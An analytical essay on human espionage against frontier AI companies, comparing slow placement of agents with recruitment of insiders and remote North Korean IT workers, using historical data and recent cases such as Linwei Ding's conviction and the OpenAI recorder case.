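Relatively few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gains. This favours a long stay, because an agent who can't tell in advance which secret will matter needs time to come across it. If an agent reports ten techniques a year and each has a 2 percent chance of being major, the chance of finding at least one major technique is 18 percent after a year, 33 percent after two and 64 percent after five.

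The gains were also particularly large in sectors where East Germany was closer to the West German level. If the same holds in AI, a state with strong companies of its own has the most to gain from an agent, although it is also the most able to get the knowledge in other ways.

Spying was probably more valuable to East Germany than it would be to a modern AI power. East Germany was cut off from much foreign technology and relied heavily on copying, whereas anyone can now read AI papers and download open-weight models. According to *Inventor Mobility After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, the Stasi also had offices inside some state-owned industrial groups, where senior employees suggested which Western technologies to look for. That should have shortened the delay between theft and use.

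The Stasi recruited the study's informants in West Germany, so the results support the value of long access in general, not of placing agents in particular. East Germany was also still behind after two decades of access. ITIF notes that West German productivity was 3.6 times as high at the end, and cites an estimate that it would have been about four times as high without the espionage. A gain of that size is valuable to a country that wants to narrow the gap, but would disappoint one that wants to lead.

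### When the deadline might fall

AI secrets may never stop mattering. They could lose their value if AI systems took over AI research and the leading company pulled so far ahead that stolen methods no longer helped anyone catch up, or if the state overtook its rivals and had nothing left to steal.

Spying on the atomic bomb had a deadline of this kind. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and after that, American secrets about how to build a first bomb were worth little to Moscow. An agent whose placement began in 1945 and took seven years would have arrived too late for those secrets, in 1952. But the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb that year, and by then Moscow had new secrets to seek.

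Forecasters don't usually estimate this date, so forecasts of very capable AI have to stand in for it. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts from experts and from superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly not physical. If such AI does arrive by 2100, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

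A deadline more than 20 years away would leave plenty of time for a seven-year placement with a five-year stay. But an AI that fell well short of the panel's definition could still take over AI research, so the deadline could come long before 2047. The institute has also said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, who forecast AI progress at the AI Futures Project, point to a much earlier date. In their *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April 2026, they estimated that AI systems' "time horizon" doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. The time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR, which devised the measure, estimated in spring 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours.

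Seven doublings would turn 16 hours into about 2,000, or a year of full-time work. At the rate in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, that would take until the second half of 2028. This date is an extrapolation, not the forecasters' prediction, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. A system that completes half of such tasks might also leave much research to people. But if the deadline did fall about two years from now, a student placement would be worth nothing, one recruitment attempt would be worth 0.10, and placing a ready researcher about 0.11.

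Governments may also set their own deadlines. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030, which is a little over three years away and too soon for a student chosen now to help. But secrets can still be useful after a political target is missed, and the government might then want them more.

A state can reasonably start a slow placement without being confident that the deadline is late. Suppose it thinks the deadline is either two years away or more than 20. If the deadline is early, the placement is worth nothing and a recruitment attempt is worth 0.10. If it is late, the placement is worth 0.50 and the recruitment attempt 0.20. The placement has the higher average value if the chance of a late deadline is above 25 percent. A state that thought an early deadline twice as likely as a late one could still reasonably prefer the placement to a single recruitment attempt,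 although not to several.

### Choosing a target years ahead

A state that recruits an employee can see which company is ahead before it chooses whom to approach, while a state that sends a student to university has to guess which company will be. If there is only an even chance that the agent ends up somewhere that still matters, the best possible value of the placement falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and it beats the recruitment attempt only if the deadline is more than 11 years away. If that chance is below 40 percent, the placement does not beat the recruitment attempt at any deadline.

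The AI industry has been hard to predict over such periods. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, and both began as research organisations with no business strategy or planned products, as Albeu's *Sa u kushton spiunazhi gjigantëve të teknologjisë?* recounts. Anthropic, now worth about $1.2 trillion, didn't exist in 2018, so nobody could have directed a student towards it then.

A company can also remain important but stop being worth spying on. An agent who joined Meta to steal its language models would have found in 2024 that anyone could download Llama 3.1-405B, although Meta's unpublished methods might still have been worth stealing.

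Aiming at a field instead of a company reduces this risk. A machine-learning researcher can apply to whichever company leads at the time and move if another overtakes it. But if AI agents keep taking over junior technical work, the job a student is preparing for may not exist by graduation.

The agent will also face the security of the 2030s, which may be much stricter than today's. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic told the Financial Times that it vets personnel strictly and monitors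 insider risk.

These descriptions come from companies and anonymous insiders. They show that security is getting tighter, but not how often the measures work. If vetting continues to improve, a placement that has a 10 percent chance today might have only a 5 percent chance by the time the student applies, and the deadline would then have to be 11 years away instead of nine.

### Agents already in the field

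The analysis so far assumes that the state starts from nothing. The best reply to doubts about slow placements is that some states may have started long ago, by steering people into computer science before today's AI companies mattered. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise this possibility when they describe agents whose training began before the state chose a target.

The dates make the reply plausible if the target was AI as a field, but not if it was these companies in particular. On the 95-month timeline, a student who first saw a company's research in November 2026 would have started in December 2018. OpenAI was then a three-year-old non-profit, and Anthropic would not be founded for more than two years. A student chosen in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out and showed how important these companies might become, would not first see a company's research until October 2030.

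However, a government that took AI seriously by 2017 could have encouraged students to specialise in it without foreseeing ChatGPT or knowing where they would work. The transformer dates from that year, as does China's national AI plan. Students who started a doctorate that autumn could have finished by 2022 and would now have about four years' experience, which is what a frontier company wants.

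Research careers can be much longer than that. A scientist of 40 may have begun a doctorate 15 years ago, before OpenAI existed and when few people expected much of neural networks. A state directing that scientist then would probably have wanted other secrets, such as chip designs or military software. It would be mostly luck if the agent were useful for AI spying today, though a state with enough agents in technical fields could expect this to happen sometimes.

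For an agent who already has the right qualifications, only the remaining wait counts. If that wait is five months, a deadline two years away leaves 19 months of access. With a 10 percent chance of success, the placement is worth 0.16, compared with 0.10 for the recruitment attempt. An early deadline therefore makes it pointless to start training students now, but it makes agents the state has already trained more attractive.

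No court has convicted anyone of being such an agent at a frontier AI company. That is weak evidence that there are none, because the agents would be new to their jobs and the companies have only recently begun to look for them. The dates show that a state could have prepared such agents in time if it had chosen to in about 2017 or 2018, but they are not evidence that any state did.

Anthropic said in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, quoted by Constantin, that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities" and expected this to continue. We can't tell from this how many of these applicants worked for a state, because people also use false identities for ordinary fraud. A count of such applicants would also leave out any agent on a directed career, who applies under a real name with a genuine degree.

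### Jacob Coxon's claim

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, claimed on Patrick Bet-David's podcast that China already had spies at both companies. When the host asked how sure he was, he said 90 percent. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the main stage of training a model. He resigned from Anthropic in September, accusing both companies of racing irresponsibly towards AI that can improve itself. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* is one of many reports of the interview.

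Coxon offered no evidence, according to UDN's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, which relays a South China Morning Post report. The closest he comes to evidence in Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026) is saying that people inside the companies talk about the subject, sometimes as a joke. He accused no particular employee, and said he did not want a witch hunt or to stereotype people for being Chinese.

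Antena 3 and UDN report that Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and cybersecurity, responded on social media that the claim seemed irresponsible. His objection has merit, because an accusation that names nobody can't be checked or answered, and it casts suspicion on thousands of people who have done nothing wrong.

Coxon saw closely how the companies handle research, so his opinion on how easily a spy could work there deserves some weight. He was not as well placed to know who was spying, since catching agents was not his job, and he acknowledged in the interview that he is not a specialist in security procedures. He also said that the companies do not check their employees' backgrounds, which conflicts with Anthropic's statement that it vets personnel strictly, though he and Anthropic could both be exaggerating.

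Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shared this suspicion. He said at a public event in March 2025 that he assumed foreign spies had already had some success at American AI companies. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that he thought they mainly wanted algorithmic knowledge that may amount to a few lines of code. Amodei would have heard more than Coxon about security incidents, but he described no case and was asking the US government for help with security at the time.

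Three days after Infobae's report on Coxon, the US Justice Department announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recording device in an executive conference room. NDTV reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. If the allegations are true, an insider was willing to spy on OpenAI's leaders. But the reported link is to Saudi Arabia, so the case doesn't support a claim about China.

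Coxon's 90 percent could be right even if very few employees were spies. Suppose each company has 5,000 employees and 6 in every 10,000 are Chinese spies, distributed at random. Each company would then have a 95 percent chance of employing at least one, and the chance that both did would be 90 percent. The figure would be the same if every spy was an ordinary employee whom China had recruited after hiring, in which case it would not be evidence about slow placements.

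Reports of the interview often add that, according to the think tank MacroPolo, 38 percent of top AI researchers working in the United States come from China and 37 percent from the United States, up from 27 and 31 percent three years earlier. Antena 3 writes that almost 40 percent of employees in American AI labs are Chinese. MacroPolo's figure covers top researchers across the country, so it doesn't show what share of the staff at OpenAI or Anthropic come from China.

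Even knowing the exact share of researchers from China at each company would not help to estimate the number of spies. That number depends on how many people a state has approached and how many of them agreed, and the share measures neither. At a company with 1,000 researchers, 380 of them from China, the share is 38 percent whether China has tasked none of them, one or ten. If it has tasked one, a company that excluded all 380 would lose more than a third of its researchers, 379 of them innocent, to remove one agent. China could still use someone from another country, as it did with Shriver.

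## Recruiting people who already work at the company

A state that recruits a serving employee avoids the slowest parts of a placement. The employer has already hired the person, checked their background and perhaps moved them to the team that holds the secret. The state only has to find someone with the access it wants, approach them and get their consent.

Recruiting an employee saves the most time when the secret is closely held. On the earlier timeline, a placed researcher who already has a doctorate needs 11 months to reach a first research insight and 35 months to get read access to weights. Some employees already have that access. If finding and persuading one of them takes a year, recruitment is almost two years faster than placement for weights, but a month slower for an ordinary insight.

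Tighter security may push states towards recruitment. The National Protective Security Authority, which advises British organisations on threats such as spying, warns in its *Insider Risk Guidance* (2025) that recruiting insiders becomes more attractive as physical and digital defences improve.

Compartmentalization, however, makes recruitment harder because it leaves fewer people worth recruiting. Suppose 2 percent of employees (an invented figure) would agree to help if the right person asked them. A company of 5,300 would have about 106 willing employees, but a restricted team of 50 would have one on average, and a 36 percent chance of having none. The state would also have to guess which team members were willing.

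### How known insiders began

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) compares 209 Americans who spied, in three groups based on when they began. It uses a database built by PERSEREC, a US Defense Department research centre on personnel security. The percentages for volunteers and recruits leave out two people because it is unclear whether they volunteered or were recruited.

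| Espionage began | People | Volunteered | Recruited by anyone | Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | Caught before passing anything | Spied for five years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 68 | 51% | 49% | 39% | 9% | 37% |
| 1980–1989 | 74 | 64% | 36% | 20% | 39% | 26% |
| 1990–2015 | 67 | 59% | 41% | 24% | 28% | 18% |

Over the whole period, 58 percent volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 28 percent, and friends or relatives recruited the rest. Many states therefore got a serving insider without searching for one, but a state can't plan around volunteers because it doesn't know when one will turn up or what that person will be able to see.

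Herbig's figures do not show how many people took a job in order to spy. "Recruited" refers only to who made the first move, not to whether the person already had the job. Montes agreed to help Cuba before she applied to the DIA, so she would count as recruited even though she was a placed agent. The database also includes leaks to the press and breaches of export controls. Traditional spying, in which someone passes protected national security information to a foreign government, makes up 78 percent of the cases since 1990.

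The Insider Data Collection Study, a British study from 2013, separated people by what they intended when they joined. NPSA quotes its main finding that 76 percent of cases were self-initiated, meaning that the person saw an opportunity after getting the job, and 6 percent were deliberate infiltration. The remaining 18 percent presumably includes employees whom outsiders recruited. NPSA quotes these shares without the number of cases. They cover insider acts in general, so the share who joined to spy for a state could be well below 6 percent.

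An American database of insiders at all kinds of organisations shows a similar pattern of recruitment. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017), outsiders had recruited or induced 157 of the insiders, or 14 percent. The outsiders did not necessarily work for states, and competitors accounted for at most 29 of the 157.

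### What undetected cases could change

All these studies count only people who were caught, and some deliberately leave out placed agents. Taylor and Snow (2010) collected data on Americans who betrayed their country, but excluded foreign agents sent to penetrate national security organisations unless they had become US citizens and been caught. Their data therefore can't show how common placed agents are.

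The British figure of 6 percent would be too low if infiltrators were less likely to be caught than other insiders. Their true share would be about 11 percent if they were half as likely to be caught, and 24 percent if they were a fifth as likely. To make up half of all insiders, they would have to be about one-sixteenth as likely to be caught. That seems a large difference, but it might be true of agents who resign after a short stay.

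The error could also go in the other direction. A placed agent is in contact with a foreign service for longer than someone who takes files on an impulse, and every contact gives investigators a chance to notice something.

A perfect count of insider spies would still not show whether recruiting employees or placing agents works better, because it would leave out failed attempts, which none of the studies counts. If states approach a hundred employees for every agent they place, recruits could outnumber placed agents among known spies even if each placement were much more likely to succeed.

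### Twitter and Google

The fastest dated case comes from Twitter. Ahmad Abouammo joined the company in November 2013 to work on media partnerships in the Middle East and North Africa. According to the US complaint described in Gizmodo's *Former Twitter Employees Charged With Spying for Saudi Arabia*, a Saudi official close to the crown prince was cultivating Twitter employees to get private data about critics of the royal family. Abouammo met the official in London in 2014 and received a watch worth about $20,000. About a week later, Abouammo allegedly began looking up a prominent critic's email address and phone number.

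That week is not comparable with Montes's nine months, because the official may already have spent months getting to know Abouammo. But it does show how little time an employee needs once they agree to help, if their existing permissions are enough.

Those permissions seem to have been broad. Twitter said that only a small group of trained and vetted employees could see sensitive account information, yet a man who worked on media partnerships could allegedly see a critic's contact details. An AI company would be similarly exposed if many employees could read its code repository, but a restricted project would be exposed only if the recruit already belonged to it.

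The complaint also accused Ali Alzabarah, an engineer who had joined Twitter in August 2013, of accessing the data of more than 6,000 users. Twitter discovered the unauthorised access and put him on leave in late 2015, as Johnson and Hay report in *Ex-Twitter employee accused of spying for Saudi Arabia granted bond*. Prosecutors said he returned to Saudi Arabia within days of learning about the investigation, according to The Seattle Times' *Federal prosecutors block the pretrial release of Seattle man*. He has not stood trial, but a US court convicted Abouammo in 2022.

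Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is the clearest case involving AI secrets, but there is no public evidence that a state recruited him. Google hired him in 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The evidence at his trial, set out in the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, gives these dates:

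| Date | What Ding did |
|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account |
| Around June 2022 | Discussed becoming chief technology officer of a young company in China |
| Early 2023 | Was founding his own AI company in China and acting as its chief executive |
| Late 2023 | Applied to a government-sponsored talent plan in Shanghai |
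| December 2023 | Downloaded the files to his own computer, less than two weeks before resigning |

The dates of the first uploads and the job discussions are approximate, so it is hard to tell which came first. In its 2024 report on the original indictment, Axios said the thefts began in 2021, shortly after the job offer.

On 29 January 2026 a jury in San Francisco found Ding guilty on all fourteen counts, seven of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body it controls, whether or not that government asked for the theft. The Justice Department says the evidence showed that Ding intended to benefit two entities controlled by the Chinese government. He was also trying to build a company, and told potential investors that he could make an AI supercomputer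 by copying and modifying Google's technology.

A state relying on someone like Ding would not have had to prepare him, get him hired or get him promoted, because Google had already employed him for more than two years when the uploads began. But the stolen material may not have reached anyone quickly. Ding downloaded the files to his own computer 8 to 19 months after uploading them. If nobody used them until then, a secret with a useful life of seven months would have been worthless, and one with a useful life of two years would have kept between 21 and 67 percent of its value. These figures are pessimistic, because Ding could have used the files earlier from his cloud account.

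The files also covered the chips, networking and software of Google's AI data centres, which are harder to copy than a training method. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a thief can reuse AI code quickly, but someone who steals a chip maker's secrets still needs the means to build the hardware. Much of what Ding took seems to be the kind of material that takes longer to use.

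### The recorder at OpenAI

Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer in the OpenAI bugging case, joined the company in July 2025. Prosecutors allege that he hid an audio recorder in an executive conference room around 28 September 2026, and OpenAI's security team found it on 30 September. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He is charged only with illegally using a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a sentence of up to five years. He has pleaded not guilty.

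If the allegation is true, an employee gained access to the conversations of a company's leaders about fourteen months after joining, without being promoted to their level. Prosecutors say he had no authority to enter the room. The leaders' discussions there included technical research, so a recording could have contained research insights.

OpenAI said in October that it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man*. That statement does not cover what people said in meetings. OpenAI recovered no files from the memory card in the device, but investigators later found 540 recordings on another of Alfozan's devices, and prosecutors say dozens captured OpenAI meetings.

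The suspicion of foreign involvement is based largely on Alfozan's contact with the unnamed Saudi royal who wanted him for an AI venture. According to a Hindustan Times report on the court filing, prosecutors say the two exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026, in which the royal asked when Alfozan would leave OpenAI. Alfozan replied that he would stay until his stock vested, meaning he fully owned the shares that were part of his pay.

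Inviting someone to leave a company for another job is ordinary recruitment, and none of the quoted messages includes a request for secrets. According to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*, prosecutors wrote in October that the engineer might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, to help a foreign government, or both.

They also pointed out that a Saudi military official had paid for Alfozan's wife to fly home. The Saudi consulate offered to cover his bail and promised not to issue him travel documents, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*. Governments often help citizens who face trial abroad, so the offer is poor evidence that Saudi Arabia directed anything he did.

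Alfozan's lawyers said the alleged conduct was wholly out of character and that he had booked his own flight to Saudi Arabia in advance. They noted that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was applying for citizenship, and urged people not to draw conclusions from his nationality.

The case for a foreign link has since weakened. In November prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Judge Alex Tse said on 24 November, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

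The government has not dropped the question entirely. Prosecutors said at the same hearing that they had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer, but engineers handle such material in their work, so having it doesn't prove theft. Prosecutors also objected that the defence was treating the investigation as complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. As of the end of November 2026, nobody has established that a foreign state directed him, so the case can't count as an example of recruitment in place.

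### Refusals and reports

Most employees would probably refuse to spy on their company. Participants in the study *Personality and situational predictors of insider threat* rated how likely they would be to carry out insider attacks in imagined situations, and their average answer was 1.7 on a scale from 1 to 5. But people may not admit to such intentions, or know what they would do under real pressure. The average also matters less to a state that can find the few people at the top of the scale.

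Money is less persuasive to employees who are already highly paid. OpenAI paid Alfozan a base salary of $385,000 plus shares, so the roughly $300,000 that Abouammo allegedly received in total would be less than a year's salary for an engineer like him. A state can offer much more, since a standard state operation, as RAND defines it, has a budget of up to $10 million. But an employee whose shares may be worth millions also has much more to lose.

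Many spies have not needed to be paid. Among Americans who began spying after 1990, money was a motive for only 28 percent, and divided loyalties for 22 percent. Herbig found that 68 percent received no payment, though some were caught before they could deliver anything. A state may also threaten an employee or their family, and a salary gives little protection against that.

A refusal does the state little harm if the employee keeps quiet about the approach. In 2020 MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, tested how often people report such approaches. Its psychologists sent three LinkedIn messages, each more direct than the last, to 300 randomly chosen employees of a medium-sized company near Washington. The messages appeared to come from a recruiter with ties to a foreign adversary. No more than 39 percent of the employees reported them, according to MITRE's *Economic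 Espionage*.

Even a 39 percent reporting rate is a serious obstacle to repeated attempts. If each approach had a 39 percent chance of being reported, the chance of at least one report would be 77 percent after three approaches and 97 percent after seven. At a rate of 10 percent, seven approaches would still be slightly more likely than not to produce a report. These figures strengthen the earlier doubt about treating seven recruitment attempts as independent.

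The true rate for a careful state could be much lower. MITRE chose its employees at random and contacted them online, whereas an intelligence officer would pick someone who seemed receptive and might spend months befriending them before asking for anything. The rate could also be higher at frontier AI companies, which now warn their staff about such approaches. The experiment did not measure how many people would have agreed to spy.

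A state may keep trying to recruit employees after one of them reports an approach. The company may not learn who was behind it, and an employee on another team may never hear of it. But the company can warn the people most likely to be approached next, and there are few of them if only 50 people know the secret.

### The wrong person and short stays

The employee a state can recruit fastest may not have access to the secrets it wants. A willing employee in sales might describe the company's customers but not its training methods, and moving to a research team would take them years, if they could do it at all. The state would then have to wait for them to qualify and advance, as it would with a placed agent.

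Willing people may also be bad at spying. Thirty-nine percent of spies who began in the 1980s were caught before they passed anything, compared with 9 percent of those who began earlier. Herbig attributes the high failure rate to young enlisted volunteers who were trying to make money. A state has years to train and assess a placed agent, and can abandon one who seems unsuitable, but it has to accept a volunteer largely as they are.

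Short stays could reduce the value of recruitment more. The earlier comparison assumed two years of access for a recruited employee and five for a placed agent. Of the 48 people in Herbig's most recent group who passed information, 14 lasted less than a year, 22 between one and five years, and 12 longer. These figures make two years a reasonable guess for a recruit, but they don't show that placed agents last longer, because Herbig doesn't separate recruits from placed agents.

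Some insiders have spied for much longer than two years. John Walker, a US Navy radioman whose exposure in 1985 led to the creation of PERSEREC, betrayed the Navy for 20 years. But a navy can keep people for a whole career, while AI researchers often change employers.

That turnover limits placed agents too. Suppose researchers stay at a company for four years. A placed agent who gets on to a restricted project after 13 months has 35 months of access to it. If the state instead recruits an employee who is already on the project, halfway through their four years, it gets 24 months. The placed agent then has access for about one and a half times as long, down from two and a half times in the earlier comparison.

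## Remote hires and contractors

A state that can't wait years for a placement, and has found no willing employee, could try to get someone into a remote job. North Korea has done this at hundreds of companies. It trains software developers, sends many of them to China and Russia, and has them take these jobs under false or stolen identities. They count as placed agents because they already work for the state when they apply, but most are after a salary. According to the FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), which several governments contributed to, the wages help pay for nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles.

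### The size of the North Korean scheme

Help Net Security's *Elite members of North Korean society fake their way into Western paychecks* (2026) reports an estimate by IBM and the security firm Flare that North Korea had 3,000 to 10,000 workers overseas in 2023, bringing in about $500 million a year. That is $50,000 to $167,000 per worker, a believable income for programmers. Hindustan Times' *A Defector Explains the Remote-Work Scam Helping North Korea Pay for Nukes* cites a higher estimate, up to $800 million in 2024, from a group of 11 countries that monitors violations of sanctions on North Korea.

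US prosecutors have documented only a small part of North Korea's remote IT worker scheme. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*, from April 2026, describes a group that used the identities of at least 80 Americans to get workers into more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. The group earned North Korea more than $5 million, about 1 percent of the scheme's estimated revenue for one year. CyberScoop's *American duo sentenced for hosting laptop farms for North Korean IT workers* covers two smaller operations, which together reached almost 70 companies and earned $1.2 million.

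Revenue per company was roughly $50,000 for the large group and $17,000 for the two smaller ones. Assuming a full-time job paid $120,000 a year, those sums equal five months' wages and less than two months' wages, respectively. The typical job was therefore probably short or part-time.

Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, has measured the length of stay more directly. In the North Korean worker cases it investigated in 2025, the median time before detection was 122 days. That figure excludes workers who haven't been detected, so the true median is probably longer.

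The scheme is still growing. Its volume doubled in 2025, according to a count by the security company CrowdStrike reported in Fortune (2026). The group behind the scheme was responsible for 47 percent of the state-sponsored operations in which a person worked manually inside a technology company's systems, according to CrowdStrike (2026).

### From application to access

There seems to be no reliable public average for the time between a worker's application and first login, but *The Women Behind North Korea's IT Worker Operations* (McKenzie, 2026) describes how fast the early steps can go. McKenzie, an independent researcher, obtained invitations to one group's Slack workspaces and followed a new recruit who had no technical skills and had never done an interview. Within days of her arrival, the group had booked her a meeting with a client's chief executive. Her role was to do the talking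 in English while other members did the programming.

Candidates who get interviews may not be hired, and one recruit is too few to show what is typical. As a guess, winning a remote programming contract might take four to eight weeks, compared with the four months assumed earlier for a research post at a frontier company.

Training the programmers takes far longer. Anton Koh, the defector in the Hindustan Times article, did so well in the entrance exams for an elite middle school that the authorities chose him for a software development track. He went abroad shortly after university. He probably gained access about ten years after he was chosen, which is longer than the student took in the earlier timeline. North Korea can fill a vacancy quickly because it already has trained people waiting. RAND attributes this advantage to states that prepare agents before choosing a target.

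Most applications fail. Conant and Tilley (2025), in *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech*, tracked more than 130 false identities for Okta, a company that sells login and identity software, and linked them to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. At most 10 percent of those first interviews led to another, which would be about five per identity, though the researchers are less confident of the 10 percent figure than of the others. A rejection does North Korea little harm, however, since the worker can apply elsewhere the next day.

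### Wages and stolen data

Conant and Tilley say that the workers' primary aim is wages, and that data theft and extortion are occasional. No reliable figure is available for the share of cases that turned to theft, and it can't be worked out from the prosecutions. The Justice Department describes in detail only one theft by the group that reached more than 100 companies, but it also says that workers accessed other sensitive data and source code.

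The victim in that case was a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Between 19 January and 2 April 2024, a period of less than eleven weeks, an overseas member of the group had repeated or continuous access to the company's laptop and files, and took technical data covered by US arms-export rules.

Employers learn of some thefts only when the job ends. WaterISAC's *North Korea IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) quotes an FBI notice about workers who held stolen code for ransom after their employers discovered them. A worker who copied code but never asked for money might not appear in any count of thefts.

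A worker who wants wages has good reason to behave. Digi24's *„Mini-armata" de angajați falși a lui Kim Jong Un a invadat Europa* reports that Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group told the Financial Times about a client who learned that an employee was a North Korean agent. The client asked whether this was certain, because the man was one of its best workers.

The scheme therefore shows that a state can get people into companies quickly and in large numbers, but it is weaker evidence of how well they would do as spies. Conant and Tilley expect North Korea's espionage units to see remote jobs as a route to deliberate theft, and report early signs of it. Such units would presumably choose fewer companies and prepare for each more carefully, so their success rate could be quite different.

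### The 25 minutes at KnowBe4

KnowBe4, a US security training company, hired a North Korean worker in 2024 as a principal software engineer for its internal AI team. According to the company's own account, *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024), staff had held four video interviews, checked references and run a background check, which came back clear because the stolen identity belonged to a real American.

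The laptop began loading malware as soon as the worker received it. Alerts started at 9:55 p.m. on 15 July, and the security team isolated the machine about 25 minutes later. Sjouwerman, then the chief executive, doesn't give the hour of delivery, but his account implies that detection followed soon after the laptop arrived.

The worker gained nothing of value. The Korea Daily's *U.S. cybersecurity firm detects a fake IT worker from North Korea* quotes a later statement by Sjouwerman that the new hire had only basic communication apps and a factory-new laptop, with no access to code or customer data. KnowBe4 keeps new employees away from its production systems.

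This attempt was unusually clumsy. Someone who spent the first weeks doing the job would have given the security software much less to detect, and Mandiant's median of four months is a better guide to how long such a person might last.

### AI companies among the targets

AI companies receive applications from these workers. Digi24 reports that Amazon has blocked at least 1,800 North Korean applicants since April 2024, according to its security chief, Stephen Schmidt, and that they increasingly seek jobs in AI and machine learning. In its statement about applicants with false identities, Anthropic does not say that any were hired.

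Conant and Tilley found a marked rise since mid-2023 in these workers' interviews at AI-focused organisations, which include businesses adding AI to an existing product. They think the workers are simply following the growth in vacancies.

There is much less evidence of hires. In a follow-up, Okta describes a worker who had done hundreds of interviews and strongly favoured AI-related roles. Okta is highly confident that one company hired him, because the company welcomed him in a LinkedIn post, but does not name the company or say whether it works on AI. KnowBe4 hired its worker for an AI team, though the company's business is security training. The defence contractor is the closest case to an AI company losing data. There is no publicly confirmed North Korean hire at a frontier AI developer.

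### What contractors can see

AI developers also depend on many people who are not on their payroll. Contract work is attractive to an impostor because the worker may not be vetted thoroughly. The FBI (2025) calls contract IT work a common way for North Koreans to get into companies, and Okta thinks firms that hire out software developers may vet them less rigorously than their clients would vet direct employees.

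Government agencies have the same problem. In July 2026 an FBI official disclosed that a North Korean operative had done remote contract work inside a US federal agency, but did not name the agency (Chukwu, 2026, *The Threat of North Korean IT Workers*).

Companies rarely publish what their contractors may open, so the table is an inference from the nature of each kind of work.

| Contractor's work | Likely to see | Unlikely to see |
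|---|---|---|
| Labelling data | Single examples and the instructions for judging them | How the company trains on the results |
| Writing expert tasks | Tasks in one field, the model's answers, perhaps the grading rules | Other writers' tasks, training code |
| Evaluating models | What a model can do, sometimes before its release | Weights, training methods |
| Running cloud services | Servers and storage; a few administrators may get close to the weights | Research discussions |
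| Cleaning, catering and office support | Whiteboards, screens and conversations | Code and files |

Contractors generally have little access to the most valuable material. Cloud administrators are the main exception, but they are also the hardest to replace with a newcomer. Office staff see little they could copy in bulk, but they might still pick up a short research insight.

Task writers are of most interest to a state that wants secrets quickly, because they are numerous and companies recruit them for knowledge of law or medicine rather than AI. They can learn what a company is training its next model to do. If a developer suddenly wanted thousands of tasks in chip design, a competitor that learned of this could infer where the model was about to improve and start collecting its own data. The information would lose most of its value once the model came out. In a hypothetical case where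 the work began six months before release and a writer reported it after one month, the competitor would have five months' notice.

The tasks are also worth money, but each writer sees few of them. If 500 people split a project of 10,000 tasks equally, each would write 20, or 0.2 percent of the total. Those 20 would reveal the subject and perhaps the grading method, but a thief who wanted the whole collection would have to get into the vendor's or developer's systems.

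### The Mercor breach

Criminals breached one such vendor, Mercor, in 2026. The $10 billion start-up recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the company confirmed the breach, which began with LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. A hacking group had planted code in the library to harvest passwords and other credentials. Developers found and removed the code within hours, but Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

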